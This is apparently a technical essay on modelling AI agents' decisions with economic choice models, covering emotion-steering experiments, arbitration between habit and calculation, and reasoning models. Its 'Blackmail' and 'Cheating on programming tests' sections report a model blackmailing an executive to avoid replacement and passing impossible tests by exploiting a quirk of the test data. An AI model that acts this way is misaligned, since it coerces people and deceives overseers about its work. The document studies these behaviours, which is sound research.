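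Across the 35 vectors tested, the size and direction of the steering effect closely followed the original correlation (r = 0.85). This is better evidence than the two extreme examples, because merely disrupting the model would not reproduce this pattern across 35 emotions.

The effect most resembles a change in utilities, since each vector acted on the description of particular options. Steering may also have changed the model's understanding of the options, making data formatting seem like a more pleasant task than it was. Sofroniew and colleagues examined that understanding for this reason. By contrast, a general mood would not change any choice if it added the same amount to the value of every activity, because softmax depends only on differences in value.

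These choices were also hypothetical. In the competition experiment described earlier, models did not work harder for outcomes they said they preferred, so a shift in stated preference may not change what an agent does.

#### Blackmail

Two further experiments measured actions. In one, the model worked as an email assistant at a fictional company. It read that another AI system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, reports that the model attempted blackmail in 22 per cent of runs across a set of such scenarios. The model was an early, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, and the released version rarely behaves this way.

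Activity along the "desperate" vector rose as the model wrote about how little time it had left and chose blackmail, and returned to normal when it went back to ordinary emails. Steering towards "desperate" increased blackmail, and steering towards "calm" reduced it. According to the summary of the study in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026), blackmail rose to 72 per cent when the model was steered towards "desperate" and away from "calm", and fell to zero with the opposite steering.

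Desperation might affect the choice to blackmail by making replacement seem worse, making blackmail seem more likely to work, or cutting short the search for alternatives. The published steering experiments don't separate these possibilities, because they varied the emotion but not what the agent stood to gain or lose. Reducing activity along the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, perhaps because the agent cared less about the consequences or thought the risk was lower.

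A moderate amount of anger increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model revealed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage. A stronger wish to avoid replacement cannot explain this disclosure. The agent may have come to value harming the executive for its own sake, or it may have stopped working out the consequences. Varying how bad the consequences of disclosure are for the agent would help to distinguish the two, since only an agent that still works out consequences should respond.

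#### Cheating on programming tests

The other experiment used programming tasks that had no honest solution. In one, the model had to write a function to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The test lists shared a mathematical property, so a function that relied on it could pass every test but would not work for lists in general. Activity along "desperate" rose with each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered this shortcut, and subsided once the tests passed. Steering towards "desperate" again increased cheating, and steering towards "calm" reduced it.

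These tasks have no honest solution, so an agent that believes none exists is right. The experiment therefore cannot show whether desperation creates that belief or makes the agent act on it more readily. Difficult tasks that have an honest solution would be more informative. If desperation increases cheating by creating the belief, giving the agent proof that an honest solution exists should bring cheating back to its normal rate.

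The model's visible text did not reliably reveal its affect-like state. With less "calm", its reasoning contained capitalised outbursts and celebrations. With more "desperate", cheating increased by just as much, but the reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical. A modeller who inferred the state from the tone of the agent's messages would miss these composed cases.

#### A state without a lasting mood

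Sofroniew and colleagues found no persistent neural activity that could serve as the assistant's emotional state. The emotion vectors mostly represent whichever emotion is relevant to the current or next few words. When the model writes a story, for example, they represent the character's emotions. Activity along these vectors just before a reply predicts the reply's emotional content better (r = 0.87) than activity at the end of the user's message (r = 0.59).

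An emotion from earlier in a conversation can still influence a language model, because the model can use its representations of earlier words. It is therefore safer for a choice model to treat the emotional state as a function of the text the language model can currently see. Economists might instead represent a person's mood as a quantity that carries over from one decision to the next and gradually fades. If an operator deletes a series of failed attempts from the language model's visible text, any desperation that depended on them should disappear at once.

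The researchers use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behaviour modelled on human emotions and produced by these representations. They state that the term does not imply that the model feels anything.

### Steering small models in games

The experiments on Sonnet, a large model, did not involve opponents with interests of their own. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, steered 23 small models in seven kinds of game, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, a trust game and a sealed-bid auction. They set these in scenes from the strategy games Diplomacy and StarCraft II, and in everyday jobs. Their steering vectors came from people's descriptions of real events that had caused anger, joy, fear, disgust, sadness or surprise.

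The researchers calculated two scores from the neutral choice y₀, the steered choice y, and the range R of possible responses:

drift = average of |y − y₀| / R

aligned drift = average of d × (y − y₀) / R

Here d is +1 or −1, depending on which way human studies suggest the emotion should move the choice, or 0 if they suggest no direction. If steering changes 10 out of 100 yes-or-no choices, 6 in the expected direction and 4 in the other, the drift is 0.10 and the aligned drift is 0.02.

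The study also steered each model with a random vector, a control that is essential for interpreting the results. The table gives averages over the games for five of the models when they reasoned before choosing.

| Model | Drift: emotion | Drift: random | Aligned drift: emotion | Aligned drift: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.393 | 0.401 | 0.063 | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.376 | 0.384 | 0.061 | 0.008 |
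| Zamba2 2.7B | 0.329 | 0.336 | 0.062 | 0.003 |
| InternVL3 1B | 0.322 | 0.328 | 0.071 | 0.004 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.246 | 0.252 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

When they reasoned first, all 23 models changed their choices slightly more under random vectors than under emotion vectors. The large drifts therefore show that small models are easy to disturb, not that they are sensitive to emotion. The evidence of sensitivity to emotion is the aligned drift, which was near zero for random vectors and clearly positive for emotion vectors in some models, though it never averaged more than about 7 per cent of the response range.

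The alignment was strongest in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. For Zamba2 2.7B in the responder's role, the aligned drift was 0.338. In people, anger at an unfair offer leads to rejection. A steered model might reject only because a refusal is the kind of text that goes with anger. Lin, Du and colleagues removed emotional wording from the options, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. Varying the size of the offer would be a stronger test, because anger at unfairness should increase rejections of low offers more than of fair ones. In the escalation game, where players keep bidding to avoid losing what they have already bid, several models moved slightly against the human pattern.

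It is also uncertain how well the vectors produced the intended states. In a separate check on Qwen2.5 models, the researchers steered one layer at a time and asked the models to name their current emotion. At strength 1, a typical value in the main experiment, the intended emotion became the most likely answer in 20 of 88 layers for anger, 3 for happiness, and none for the other four emotions. The main experiment steered about a third of the layers at once, so its effect was probably larger, but the check gives little support to the results for fear and sadness in particular.

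In 18 of the 23 models, emotion vectors caused more drift when the model reasoned before choosing. Lin, Du and colleagues suggest that an early bias accumulates as the reasoning gets longer. Random vectors also caused more drift with reasoning in 19 of the 23, so any disturbance probably accumulates this way. In a mixed model, a longer chain of reasoning is therefore not a reliable sign that the calculating component has taken over.

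### Steering an agent that plans and checks

Building an agent from several modules lets researchers see which stage of a decision an affect-like state affects. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) built one from Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. A planner proposed steps, an executor carried them out and reported its confidence in the results, and a decider judged the plans and picked the final answer.

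Sun and colleagues steered three scales from psychology rather than separate emotions. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, arousal measures intensity, and dominance measures the sense of being in control. They located each scale with a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The settings ran from −10 to +10, with zero as neutral.

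Most of the effects followed an inverted U, with the best results at moderate settings. The rational selection rate is the share of cases in which the decider picked the candidate answer with the highest reported confidence. This measure comes close to the calculating component of a mixed model. The rate peaked at +3 on all three scales, where it was on average 42.4 per cent higher than at negative settings.

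A higher rate could mean greater precision or a larger mixture weight, with the decider using a shortcut less often. The gaps in confidence between the candidates would help to distinguish these explanations. If precision has risen, the remaining errors should mostly involve candidates with similar confidence. If the decider is using the shortcut less often, errors should decline even where one candidate has much higher confidence than the others.

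At a valence of +3, the agent was most likely to pick the answer it was most confident in, but it completed the most tasks at −3. Sun and colleagues suggest that a slightly negative state promotes deeper analysis. In terms of the choice model, a state can make an agent follow its beliefs more closely while making those beliefs less accurate.

The steering also changed how much the agent deliberated. At an arousal of +3, it revised its plans 46 per cent less often than in the neutral state. The executor changed least, probably because much of its work was running tools.

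The reported improvements in success, 16 to 28 per cent over neutral depending on the scale, are probably too high. They come from comparing neutral with the best of several settings, and the best of several noisy results tends to beat neutral even when steering has no effect. The overall pattern is more credible, because steering randomly chosen features reduced the variation in performance by 70.9 per cent. However, that control tested the model alone on logic questions, so it does not show how much of the agent's behaviour a random disturbance would reproduce.

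An inverted U also rules out the simplest way of putting affect into a mixed model, in which the mixture weight rises or falls steadily with the strength of the state. A squared term would allow it to do both:

w(s) = w₀ + b × s − c × s²

Here s is the setting on one scale and w₀ is the weight in the neutral state. The modeller estimates b and c, with c positive, and keeps the result between 0 and 1.

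### What a functional emotion would have to do

Goldenberg and Gross accept that Sonnet's representations affect what it does, but object to calling these representations functional emotions. In their view, having an emotion involves interpreting a situation in light of one's concerns and reorganising how one processes information. A frightened person attends more narrowly to the threat, decides faster and prepares to act, and these changes last as long as the fear does.

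They find partial support for the interpretive role, since Sonnet's representations respond to context. But they consider the consistency of the vectors a problem. Studies of the human brain have not found a distinct and stable pattern of activity for each emotion, and the pattern for fear varies between people and occasions. To them, a single consistent fear vector looks more like knowledge of the concept of fear than a state of fear.

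This objection is weaker than it appears. Each vector comes from averaging over 1,200 stories, which yields one direction per emotion however much the individual cases vary. A vector's existence therefore does not show that the underlying activity is uniform, and showing that would require measuring the variation separately. The method gives just as little support to the opposite view, because stories about frightened characters are just what one would use to find a representation of the concept of fear.

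Goldenberg and Gross point out that a language model performs the same fixed sequence of computations for every token. They conclude that Sonnet's representations do not reorganise its processing by narrowing its attention, speeding up its decisions or shifting its motivation, and that they influence the output like any other feature of the context. But a fixed sequence does not rule out such changes, because the weight a model gives to earlier words depends on what they are, and a model that reasons in text can use more or fewer tokens before it decides. Goldenberg and Gross themselves complain that the study concentrated on what the model produced, which makes it poor evidence that no such changes occur.

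Sun and colleagues found that agents replanned less, which is a change in how an agent reaches a decision and so is closer to what Goldenberg and Gross require. However, the researchers maintained the state from outside the agent, so their result does not show that an emotional situation would trigger the change or that the change would last for a whole episode.

Goldenberg and Gross compare a language model to a group under threat, whose attention can narrow and whose decisions can speed up even though the fear belongs to no single body. On their account, an affect-like state requires neither a body nor conscious feeling. The supplier example suggests a way to test for narrowed attention. After an alarming email, a buyer that has only become more averse to losses would still respond to changes in price, punctuality and the audit result. A buyer whose attention has narrowed should respond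 strongly to signs of another failure and hardly at all to the other information, and should decide in fewer steps.

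## What decides which process controls a choice

The mixture weight w gives the share of choices that the calculating component makes, but not what determines it. If w = 0.6, an agent might pick a process at random each time, calculating in 60 per cent of cases. Alternatively, 60 per cent of the agents in a group might always calculate and the rest never. An agent might also calculate only when the effort seems worthwhile, or it might have a single process that starts from a habit and departs from it as far as the payoffs justify. These four designs can make similar predictions for one offer and very different ones for the next, so a modeller who fits the wrong one may predict badly when circumstances change.

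### Raising the stakes

The supplier's contract is worth +1, and a calculating component with β = 0.5 accepts it with probability 0.62. If the agent calculates with a fixed probability w = 0.6 and otherwise follows a heuristic of declining every offer, it accepts with probability 0.6 × 0.62 = 0.37. If every amount becomes ten times larger, the contract is worth +10 and the calculating component accepts 99 per cent of the time. The agent's probability of accepting still rises only to 0.60, and no better contract can raise it further, because the heuristic makes four choices in ten whatever is at stake.

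A population in which 60 per cent of agents calculate and 40 per cent always decline has the same average acceptance rates, 0.37 and 0.60, but an agent's past choices help identify which process it uses. A single acceptance shows that an agent calculates, while ten refusals of the original contract in a row leave less than one chance in 10,000 that it does. At the higher stakes, one refusal reduces that chance to 1 per cent. If every agent had the same fixed w, past choices would not help predict which process an agent will use next.

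An agent that weighs the cost of thinking can have a mixture weight of the form

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−(B − c)))

Here B is the benefit the agent expects from calculating and c is the cost, both in the same units as the payoffs. This design fits the resource-rational approach of Lieder and Griffiths. The agent has to estimate B before it calculates, so it must rely on a rough cue. Suppose it takes B to be 5 per cent of the largest amount in the contract, and c is 0.6. For the original contract, B is 1 and w is 0.60. At ten times the stakes, B is 10, w is almost 1, and the agent accepts 99 per cent of the time. An affect-like state could enter this formula by raising c.

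The last design blends values with a default policy q₀, the probabilities with which the agent would act if nothing were at stake:

p(a) ∝ q₀(a) × exp(β × u(a))

With two actions, the agent multiplies the default odds by exp(β × the difference in value). If the agent accepts 20 per cent of the time by default, the odds of accepting the original contract are 0.25 × 1.65 = 0.41, a probability of 0.29. At ten times the stakes, the odds are 0.25 × 148 = 37, a probability of 0.97.

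| Design | Original (+10 or −20) | Ten times the stakes (+100 or −200) | Larger amounts, same expected value (+100 or −230) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed chance of calculating | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Population of types, average | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Arbitration by cost of thinking | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Blend with a default | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.29 |

Cost-based arbitration and the blend respond almost identically to higher stakes, but they respond differently to the contract in the last column. Its amounts are large but it is still worth only +1, so the blend treats it like the original. An agent that uses cost-based arbitration calculates because the amounts are large, and then accepts as often as any other agent that calculates.

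These predictions assume that β stays the same as the amounts grow. An agent that judges each amount relative to the others on offer would respond much less to higher stakes under every design. Not all language models behave as the calculation assumes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment of Huynh and colleagues, GPT-4o and Mistral Large reacted to larger stakes in opposite ways.

### Types of people

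Economists look for types of decision-maker by fitting several models of choice to a group at once and calculating the probability that each person follows each model. Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper (*Risk and Rationality*, 2010) applied this method to choices over real gains and losses in two Swiss experiments and one Chinese one. About 80 per cent of the participants distorted probabilities in line with prospect theory, in which people typically give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. The other 20 per cent came close to maximising expected value. The method assigned individuals to one type with probabilities near one, which would be hard to explain if everybody switched between two processes with the same fixed probability.

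The majority were not following a heuristic in the strict sense, because someone who distorts probabilities may still weigh every outcome. The number of types also depends on which patterns the modeller allows for. Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto (2021) used a model in which the other available options could also influence a choice. They found three types, with prospect theory describing 38 per cent of participants.

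In *Rationality on the rise*, Fehr-Duda, Bruhin and colleagues (2010) sorted participants into types by how they made choices and tested how each type responded to higher stakes. In Beijing, 153 participants chose between lotteries and guaranteed amounts. Half the lotteries had outcomes of 4 to 55 yuan and half 65 to 950 yuan, with a top prize of about a student's monthly allowance. The researchers paid each participant for one randomly chosen decision at each stakes level. Higher stakes made people more risk-averse over gains, and the whole change came from the 73 per cent who distorted probabilities. The remaining participants maximised expected value at both levels.

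The stakes changed how the majority weighed probabilities but hardly changed how they valued money. They put less weight on the chance of winning, but only for gains, not when the same lotteries were presented as losses. None of the four designs predicts this change in weighting if its components stay fixed. Better calculation alone doesn't explain it either, because lower weights correct the overweighting of small chances but worsen the underweighting of large ones.

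Using real money may change the result of such a test. Fehr-Duda and colleagues cite experiments by Charles Holt and Susan Laury in which risk aversion rose as real stakes grew, but not as hypothetical ones did. The stakes in a language model's prompt are usually hypothetical. If a model's acceptance rate levels off well below one, the model may have a fixed w, or it may treat a hypothetical $100 much like a hypothetical $10.

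### Arbitration by uncertainty

An agent could instead rely on whichever process it expects to be more accurate. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed this account of animal behaviour in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*. They compared planning, which works out where each step leads and values the result, with caching, which stores one number per action to summarise the reward it eventually brings. Looking up a cached value takes almost no computation, but the number does not record what the reward is. Reinforcement learning researchers call planning model-based and caching model-free.

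Experiments with rats can distinguish planning from caching. A hungry rat learns to press a lever and then enter a food tray. Experimenters then make the food less attractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill, and test whether it still presses the lever when no food arrives. A rat that plans should press less straight away, while one that relies on a cached value should keep pressing because that value hasn't been updated. Rats pressed less after moderate training. After extensive training they kept pressing, unless the task offered two actions that led to two different foods.

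Daw and colleagues explain this pattern by how uncertain each system is about an action's true value. This uncertainty is different from risk, because an action can be risky even when the agent knows its value exactly. Planning makes efficient use of a few experiences, but each step of looking ahead adds computational error. Caching avoids this error but learns slowly. For each action, the model uses the value from the more certain system.

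For example, suppose that after n orders, a buyer's planned value has a variance of 20/n plus 1 for each step between the decision and the outcome, and its cached value has a variance of 60/n. Caching becomes more certain than planning, and takes over, after the fortieth order for a decision one step from the outcome and after the twentieth for a decision two steps away. Daw and colleagues also assumed that conditions can change, which makes old experience less relevant and prevents the cached value from ever becoming fully certain. In their simulations, planning therefore kept control of the action nearest the reward however long training lasted, while caching eventually took over the earlier action.

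Raising the stakes would not reveal this kind of arbitration, because multiplying all payoffs by ten multiplies both variances by 100 and the same system remains the more certain one. A researcher has to vary experience or the length of the plan instead. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration* varied a task's complexity and the uncertainty about its structure. It reports that people planned more as the task became more complex, which a simple wish to save effort would not predict. When complexity and uncertainty were both high, they fell back on model-free choice.

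A direct counterpart to the rat experiment is to let a purchasing agent order the same part many times, then tell it that the product using the part has been discontinued. A planning agent stops ordering. In the trading experiment of Arike and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku failed to sell its old shares after its goal changed, which resembles the behaviour of the extensively trained rats. However, the source of the habit must be different. A language model's weights do not change during a run, so any habit that forms during the run has to come from the text of its earlier actions.

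### The two-step task

The two-step task, described in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, tests for planning on every trial. A participant first chooses between two options, L1 and R1. L1 usually leads to a green screen and R1 to a yellow one, but each sometimes leads to the other screen. The participant then chooses again on that screen and may receive a reward. The chances of reward drift over time, so the participant has to keep learning.

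The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose a participant chooses L1, unexpectedly lands on the yellow screen and wins. Someone who repeats rewarded actions will choose L1 again, while a planner will be more inclined to choose R1, because it usually leads to yellow.

| What happened after choosing L1 | Repeating rewarded actions | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Green screen (usual), reward | L1 becomes more likely | L1 becomes more likely |
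| Green screen (usual), no reward | L1 becomes less likely | L1 becomes less likely |
| Yellow screen (rare), reward | L1 becomes more likely | L1 becomes less likely |
| Yellow screen (rare), no reward | L1 becomes less likely | L1 becomes more likely |

Suppose the usual transition occurs 70 per cent of the time and the planner estimates the chance of reward at 0.6 on green and 0.3 on yellow. L1 is worth 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51, and R1 is worth 0.39. If the win raises the estimate for yellow to 0.65, L1 rises to 0.615 and R1 to 0.635, so the planner switches to R1. Researchers usually fit a combination of both strategies to the whole sequence of choices, as *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (2017) does.

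The same numbers show that the original task gives people little incentive to plan. Before the win, choosing the better first option raised the chance of reward by only 12 percentage points, although the screens differed by 30. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes this weakness and therefore also uses data from a newer version in which planning increases reward more. A participant who rarely plans in the original version may be able to plan but find it not worth the effort. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) treats arbitration as this kind of trade-off, between accuracy and computational demand.

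Artificial agents can show the planner's pattern of choices without having a separate planner. In 2018 a DeepMind team led by Jane Wang used a model-free algorithm to train a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next. After training, the network's choices in the two-step task looked model-based, even with its weights fixed. Knowing how an agent was trained is therefore not enough to tell how it chooses.

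The pattern doesn't prove planning either, because an agent could produce every entry in the planning column by following the rule "repeat the first choice if a usual transition was rewarded or a rare one was not; otherwise switch". This rule uses two facts about the last trial and compares no values. An experimenter could distinguish a planner from an agent following the rule by announcing that L1 will now usually lead to yellow and R1 to green. The planner would immediately reconsider its first choice using what it knows about the screens, while the other agent would have no reason to do so until another trial had ended.

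### Default policies

The blend with a default has a derivation much like that of softmax. The agent chooses probabilities q(a) to maximise

Σ q(a) × u(a) − (1/β) × Σ q(a) × ln(q(a)/q₀(a))

The second sum, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the agent departs from its default. If the default makes all actions equally likely, the solution is ordinary softmax. If the default gives an action zero probability, the agent never chooses it, whatever the payoff. The stakes example therefore used a default acceptance rate of 0.2 instead of a rule of always declining. With that default, the agent accepts more than half the time once the contract is worth more than about 2.8.

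Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, built a reinforcement-learning agent on this idea. It has a control network, which chooses the actions, and a default network, which learns to imitate the control network while staying as simple as possible. Training maximises

expected reward − λ × (complexity of the default + departure from the default)

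where λ plays the role of 1/β. The default network thus learns what the agent does most of the time and leaves out details that matter only occasionally. Agents trained this way learned new tasks faster than agents without the penalty, because old solutions gave them a useful starting point.

In one simulation, a cue indicated which of two places was the agent's goal, and one place was the goal more often than the other. The complete agent followed the cue. When the researchers removed the control network, the agent always went to the more frequent goal, because the default network received the cue but had learned to ignore it. Some patients with damage to the front of the brain similarly go to familiar places when asked to go elsewhere.

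The team found the same division in the Stroop task, where the word "red" may appear in blue and the agent must either read the word or name the colour. Reading was more common in training, so the default network responded to the word alone, and the control network had to override it when the task was to name the colour. When the agent could choose between blocks of trials, it preferred those with fewer conflicts between word and colour, much as people tend to avoid mental effort.

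The control network always selects the action, and the default network affects that choice through the penalty on departures from the default. No separate arbitrator decides between the two networks. An observer could still describe the choices as a mixture of habit and deliberation, and might then wrongly look for a switch between them. The comparisons with human behaviour are mostly qualitative. The simulations show that a single design can reproduce several familiar effects, but not that it predicts individual choices better than a two-process model.

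A practical way to estimate the default of a language model that reasons in text is to make it answer before any reasoning and record the probability of each answer. If the blend is right, the model's probabilities after reasoning should depart from these only as far as the payoffs justify.

### Written reasoning as a switch

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, while others answer at once or with a brief explanation. Writing out reasoning may therefore determine whether a model uses heuristics or calculation. If so, models that write out their reasoning should respond to payoffs and ignore irrelevant features of the prompt.

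#### Reasoning and conversational models

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested 20 language models and 360 people on choices between two lotteries. They varied the order of the options, whether the outcomes were gains or losses, and whether the prompt asked for an explanation. Some prompts stated the odds, such as a 70 per cent chance of $100. Others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs, from which the model had to infer the odds.

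The leading commercial and open models fell into two groups. The choices of the three reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated at 0.86 or more with those of an agent that maximises expected payoff, and the order of the options barely affected them. For the four conversational models, the correlation was below 0.5 and the order of the options had a strong effect. An average over all seven would look like the behaviour of a single mixed agent, although the group is closer to a mix of distinct types of agent.

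Ge and colleagues also fitted a version of prospect theory with separate softmax precisions for gains and losses. The table shows the precision for gains, which they capped at 1,000, and the correlation between the fitted model's predictions and held-out choices.

| Chooser | Precision: stated odds | Precision: past payoffs | Held-out correlation: stated odds | Held-out correlation: past payoffs |
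|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (reasoning) | 1000 | 460 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 832 | 1000 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 815 | 147 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 221 | 4.81 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1 | 205 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 181 | 11 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 2.61 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| People | 96 | 7 | 0.79 | 0.53 |

With stated odds, most of the models had similar attitudes to risk and similar probability weights, and differed mainly in precision. Part of the conversational models' low precision is probably a position habit rather than noise, as in the forced choices of Mazeika and colleagues. A conversational model usually gives the same answer when it sees the same prompt repeatedly, but the answer often changes when the options swap places. A mixed model with a position rule should therefore predict these choices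 better than a lower β does. Ge and colleagues warn that their data do not determine the exact parameters, so the broad contrast is more reliable than any single value.

Asking conversational models to write more did not make them behave like reasoning models. Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most of them closer to maximising expected payoff, but asking for a mathematical explanation often undid some of the improvement. The study did not control whether models explained before or after choosing, so some explanations may have come too late to guide the choice.

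Comparisons of open models suggest that training matters more. For gains with stated odds, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a precision of 57, while the related model trained for mathematics reached the cap of 1,000. The mathematics-trained model's precision was only 7 when it had to work out the odds from past payoffs, so its training helped much less there than when the problem was already a calculation. Qwen3-30B-Thinking had high precision in both conditions. The whole study used variations on three pairs of lotteries, too few to show how widely the division into two groups applies.

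#### Before and after reasoning

Comparing different models doesn't show what reasoning changes within a single decision. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The agent had to collect a key and unlock a door to reach a goal in a 9 × 9 grid of walls and open cells. At each step it saw the whole grid as text, reasoned, and moved one cell.

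The researchers estimated the agent's beliefs with probes, small classifiers that use the model's internal activations to predict the agent's position, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. They inferred the value of each state from the agent's moves, assuming softmax choice. They used these estimates to calculate the belief-action gap twice, once for a move they forced the agent to make before any reasoning and once for the move it made after reasoning.

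| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Expected gain from knowing the true state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Entropy of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 |

The gap fell by 43 per cent while the decoded belief became less certain. On the 762 decisions in states absent from the probes' training data, the gap fell from 0.316 to 0.199. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs more certain.

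This may overstate the improvement, because a vaguer belief tends to reduce the gap by itself. Suppose moving left is better by 1 in one cell and moving right is better by 1 in another. An agent that is sure of its cell and moves the wrong way has a gap of 1. If the decoded belief gives each cell a probability of one half, both moves have the same expected value and the gap is zero whichever way the agent moves. The lower certainty may also come from the probes rather than the agent, which could see its position throughout. Its final activations may contain less information about where it is and more about where it is going.

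Another difficulty is that the values used to calculate the first gap, which the researchers inferred before reasoning, barely describe the agent's choices. They predicted 29.2 per cent of held-out moves, while guessing among four moves would be right 25 per cent of the time. Values estimated separately after reasoning predicted 45.2 per cent. This improvement is some evidence that values had more influence after reasoning, and it does not depend on the decoded beliefs.

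To find out when the agent settled on a move, the researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points in 1,276 decisions and forced it to choose. The average probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. In the median case, the preferred move stopped changing 49 per cent of the way through. When the text explicitly committed to a move, the preference had almost always settled before that point, typically 523 tokens earlier. These results are another reason not to treat a long reasoning trace as a sign of calculation.

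The agent seldom changed its preference because it had corrected a belief about its current state. The accuracy of its answers to questions about that state changed in only 14 of the 682 cases. The agent was probably revising its view of which move to make rather than where it was, although the grid was fully visible, so it had few false beliefs to correct.

The written reasoning still influenced the choice. When the researchers paired the grid from one decision with the beginning of the agent's reasoning from another, the agent gave the move that matched the reasoning a probability of about 0.6 to 0.67, and the move that matched the grid 0.13 to 0.17. Adding a sentence that declared the second-favourite move correct reversed the agent's preference every time when it gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and 62.5 per cent of the time when that probability was 0.95 or more. Trusting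 an assertion that contradicts the visible grid looks more like a heuristic than like calculation. Written reasoning can therefore control an action even when weighing outcomes does not.

#### Longer reasoning and inconsistent errors

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models many times on the same science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. They split the error into squared bias and variance, where variance measures how much a model's answers differ between runs. The share of the error due to variance, which they call "error-incoherence", was higher on tasks where models reasoned longer or took more actions. This is the opposite of what we would expect if reasoning reliably put a calculating process in control, since longer reasoning should then make an agent more consistent.

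The share partly reflects accuracy. On a single question with two possible answers, with error measured as squared error, it equals the probability of answering correctly. If accepting the supplier's contract is correct, an agent that accepts 37 per cent of the time has an incoherence of 0.37. An agent that accepts 60 per cent of the time has an incoherence of 0.60, even though it makes fewer mistakes.

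Hägele and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing runs of above-median length with shorter runs on the same question. Average accuracy was similar in the two groups, but incoherence was substantially higher in the longer runs. For example, a model that always solves the first of two tasks and never the second has an incoherence of 0, while a model that solves each task on half its attempts has an incoherence of 0.5, even though both are right half the time.

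Indecision may cause long runs, rather than result from them. An agent that wavers between answers will write more. For example, gpt-oss-20b changed its preferred move six times on average before settling. Assigning a reasoning budget is a better test of cause because the agent does not choose the budget. Larger budgets improved accuracy on the science questions and slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suggest that a larger budget leaves room to backtrack and correct errors. A modeller can therefore let w or β depend on the assigned budget, but should treat an unusually long trace within that budget as a warning that the next run may end differently.

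## Modelling how an agent reasons about other players

When an agent's payoff depends on what another player does, the agent needs a model of that player before it can calculate what to do. An odd choice can then come from a mistake in the calculation, or from a sound calculation based on a wrong model of the other player.

### Types and Bayesian equilibrium

A buyer and a supplier may each need a belief about what the other believes, and so on without end. The economist John Harsanyi made such problems manageable in 1967 and 1968. He gave each player a type, which sums up everything the player privately knows, including its own payoffs and its beliefs about others. Players know their own type and the probabilities of the other players' types. For a player of type t, action a is worth

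EU(a | t) = Σ p(t′ | t) × u(a, s(t′))

The sum runs over the other player's possible types t′. Type t has utility function u, and s(t′) is the action that type t′ takes. In a Bayesian equilibrium, every type of every player does as well as it can, given what all the other types do.

Suppose 60 per cent of suppliers always send good parts and 40 per cent are opportunists. An opportunist that cuts corners gains 5 if the buyer does not inspect and loses 15 if it does. Inspecting costs the buyer 2 and prevents a loss of 20 if the parts are bad. In equilibrium, opportunists cut corners a quarter of the time, so the buyer's expected loss without inspection is 0.4 × 0.25 × 20 = 2, the same as the cost of inspecting. The buyer inspects a quarter of the time, so an opportunist expects to gain 0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 15 = 0 from cutting corners.

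Each side's probabilities make the other side indifferent between its options. So if bad parts cost the buyer 40 instead of 20, the buyer would still inspect a quarter of the time, but the opportunists would cut corners half as often.

Nash equilibrium requires players to have correct beliefs about one another's strategies and to respond to those beliefs without error. Evans and Prokopenko (2021), in *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency*, classify alternative models by which of these requirements they drop. Quantal response equilibrium allows errors in how players respond but keeps their beliefs correct, while level-k and cognitive hierarchy models allow wrong beliefs but, in their original form, no errors in responding to them.

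### Quantal response equilibrium

In a quantal response equilibrium, every player chooses by softmax. Each player's expected utilities depend on the other players' choice probabilities, so the modeller has to solve for all the probabilities together.

A game called asymmetric matching pennies shows how this differs from ordinary equilibrium. Each cell gives Row's payoff and then Column's.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
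|---|---|---|
| Row plays Up | X, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row plays Down | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

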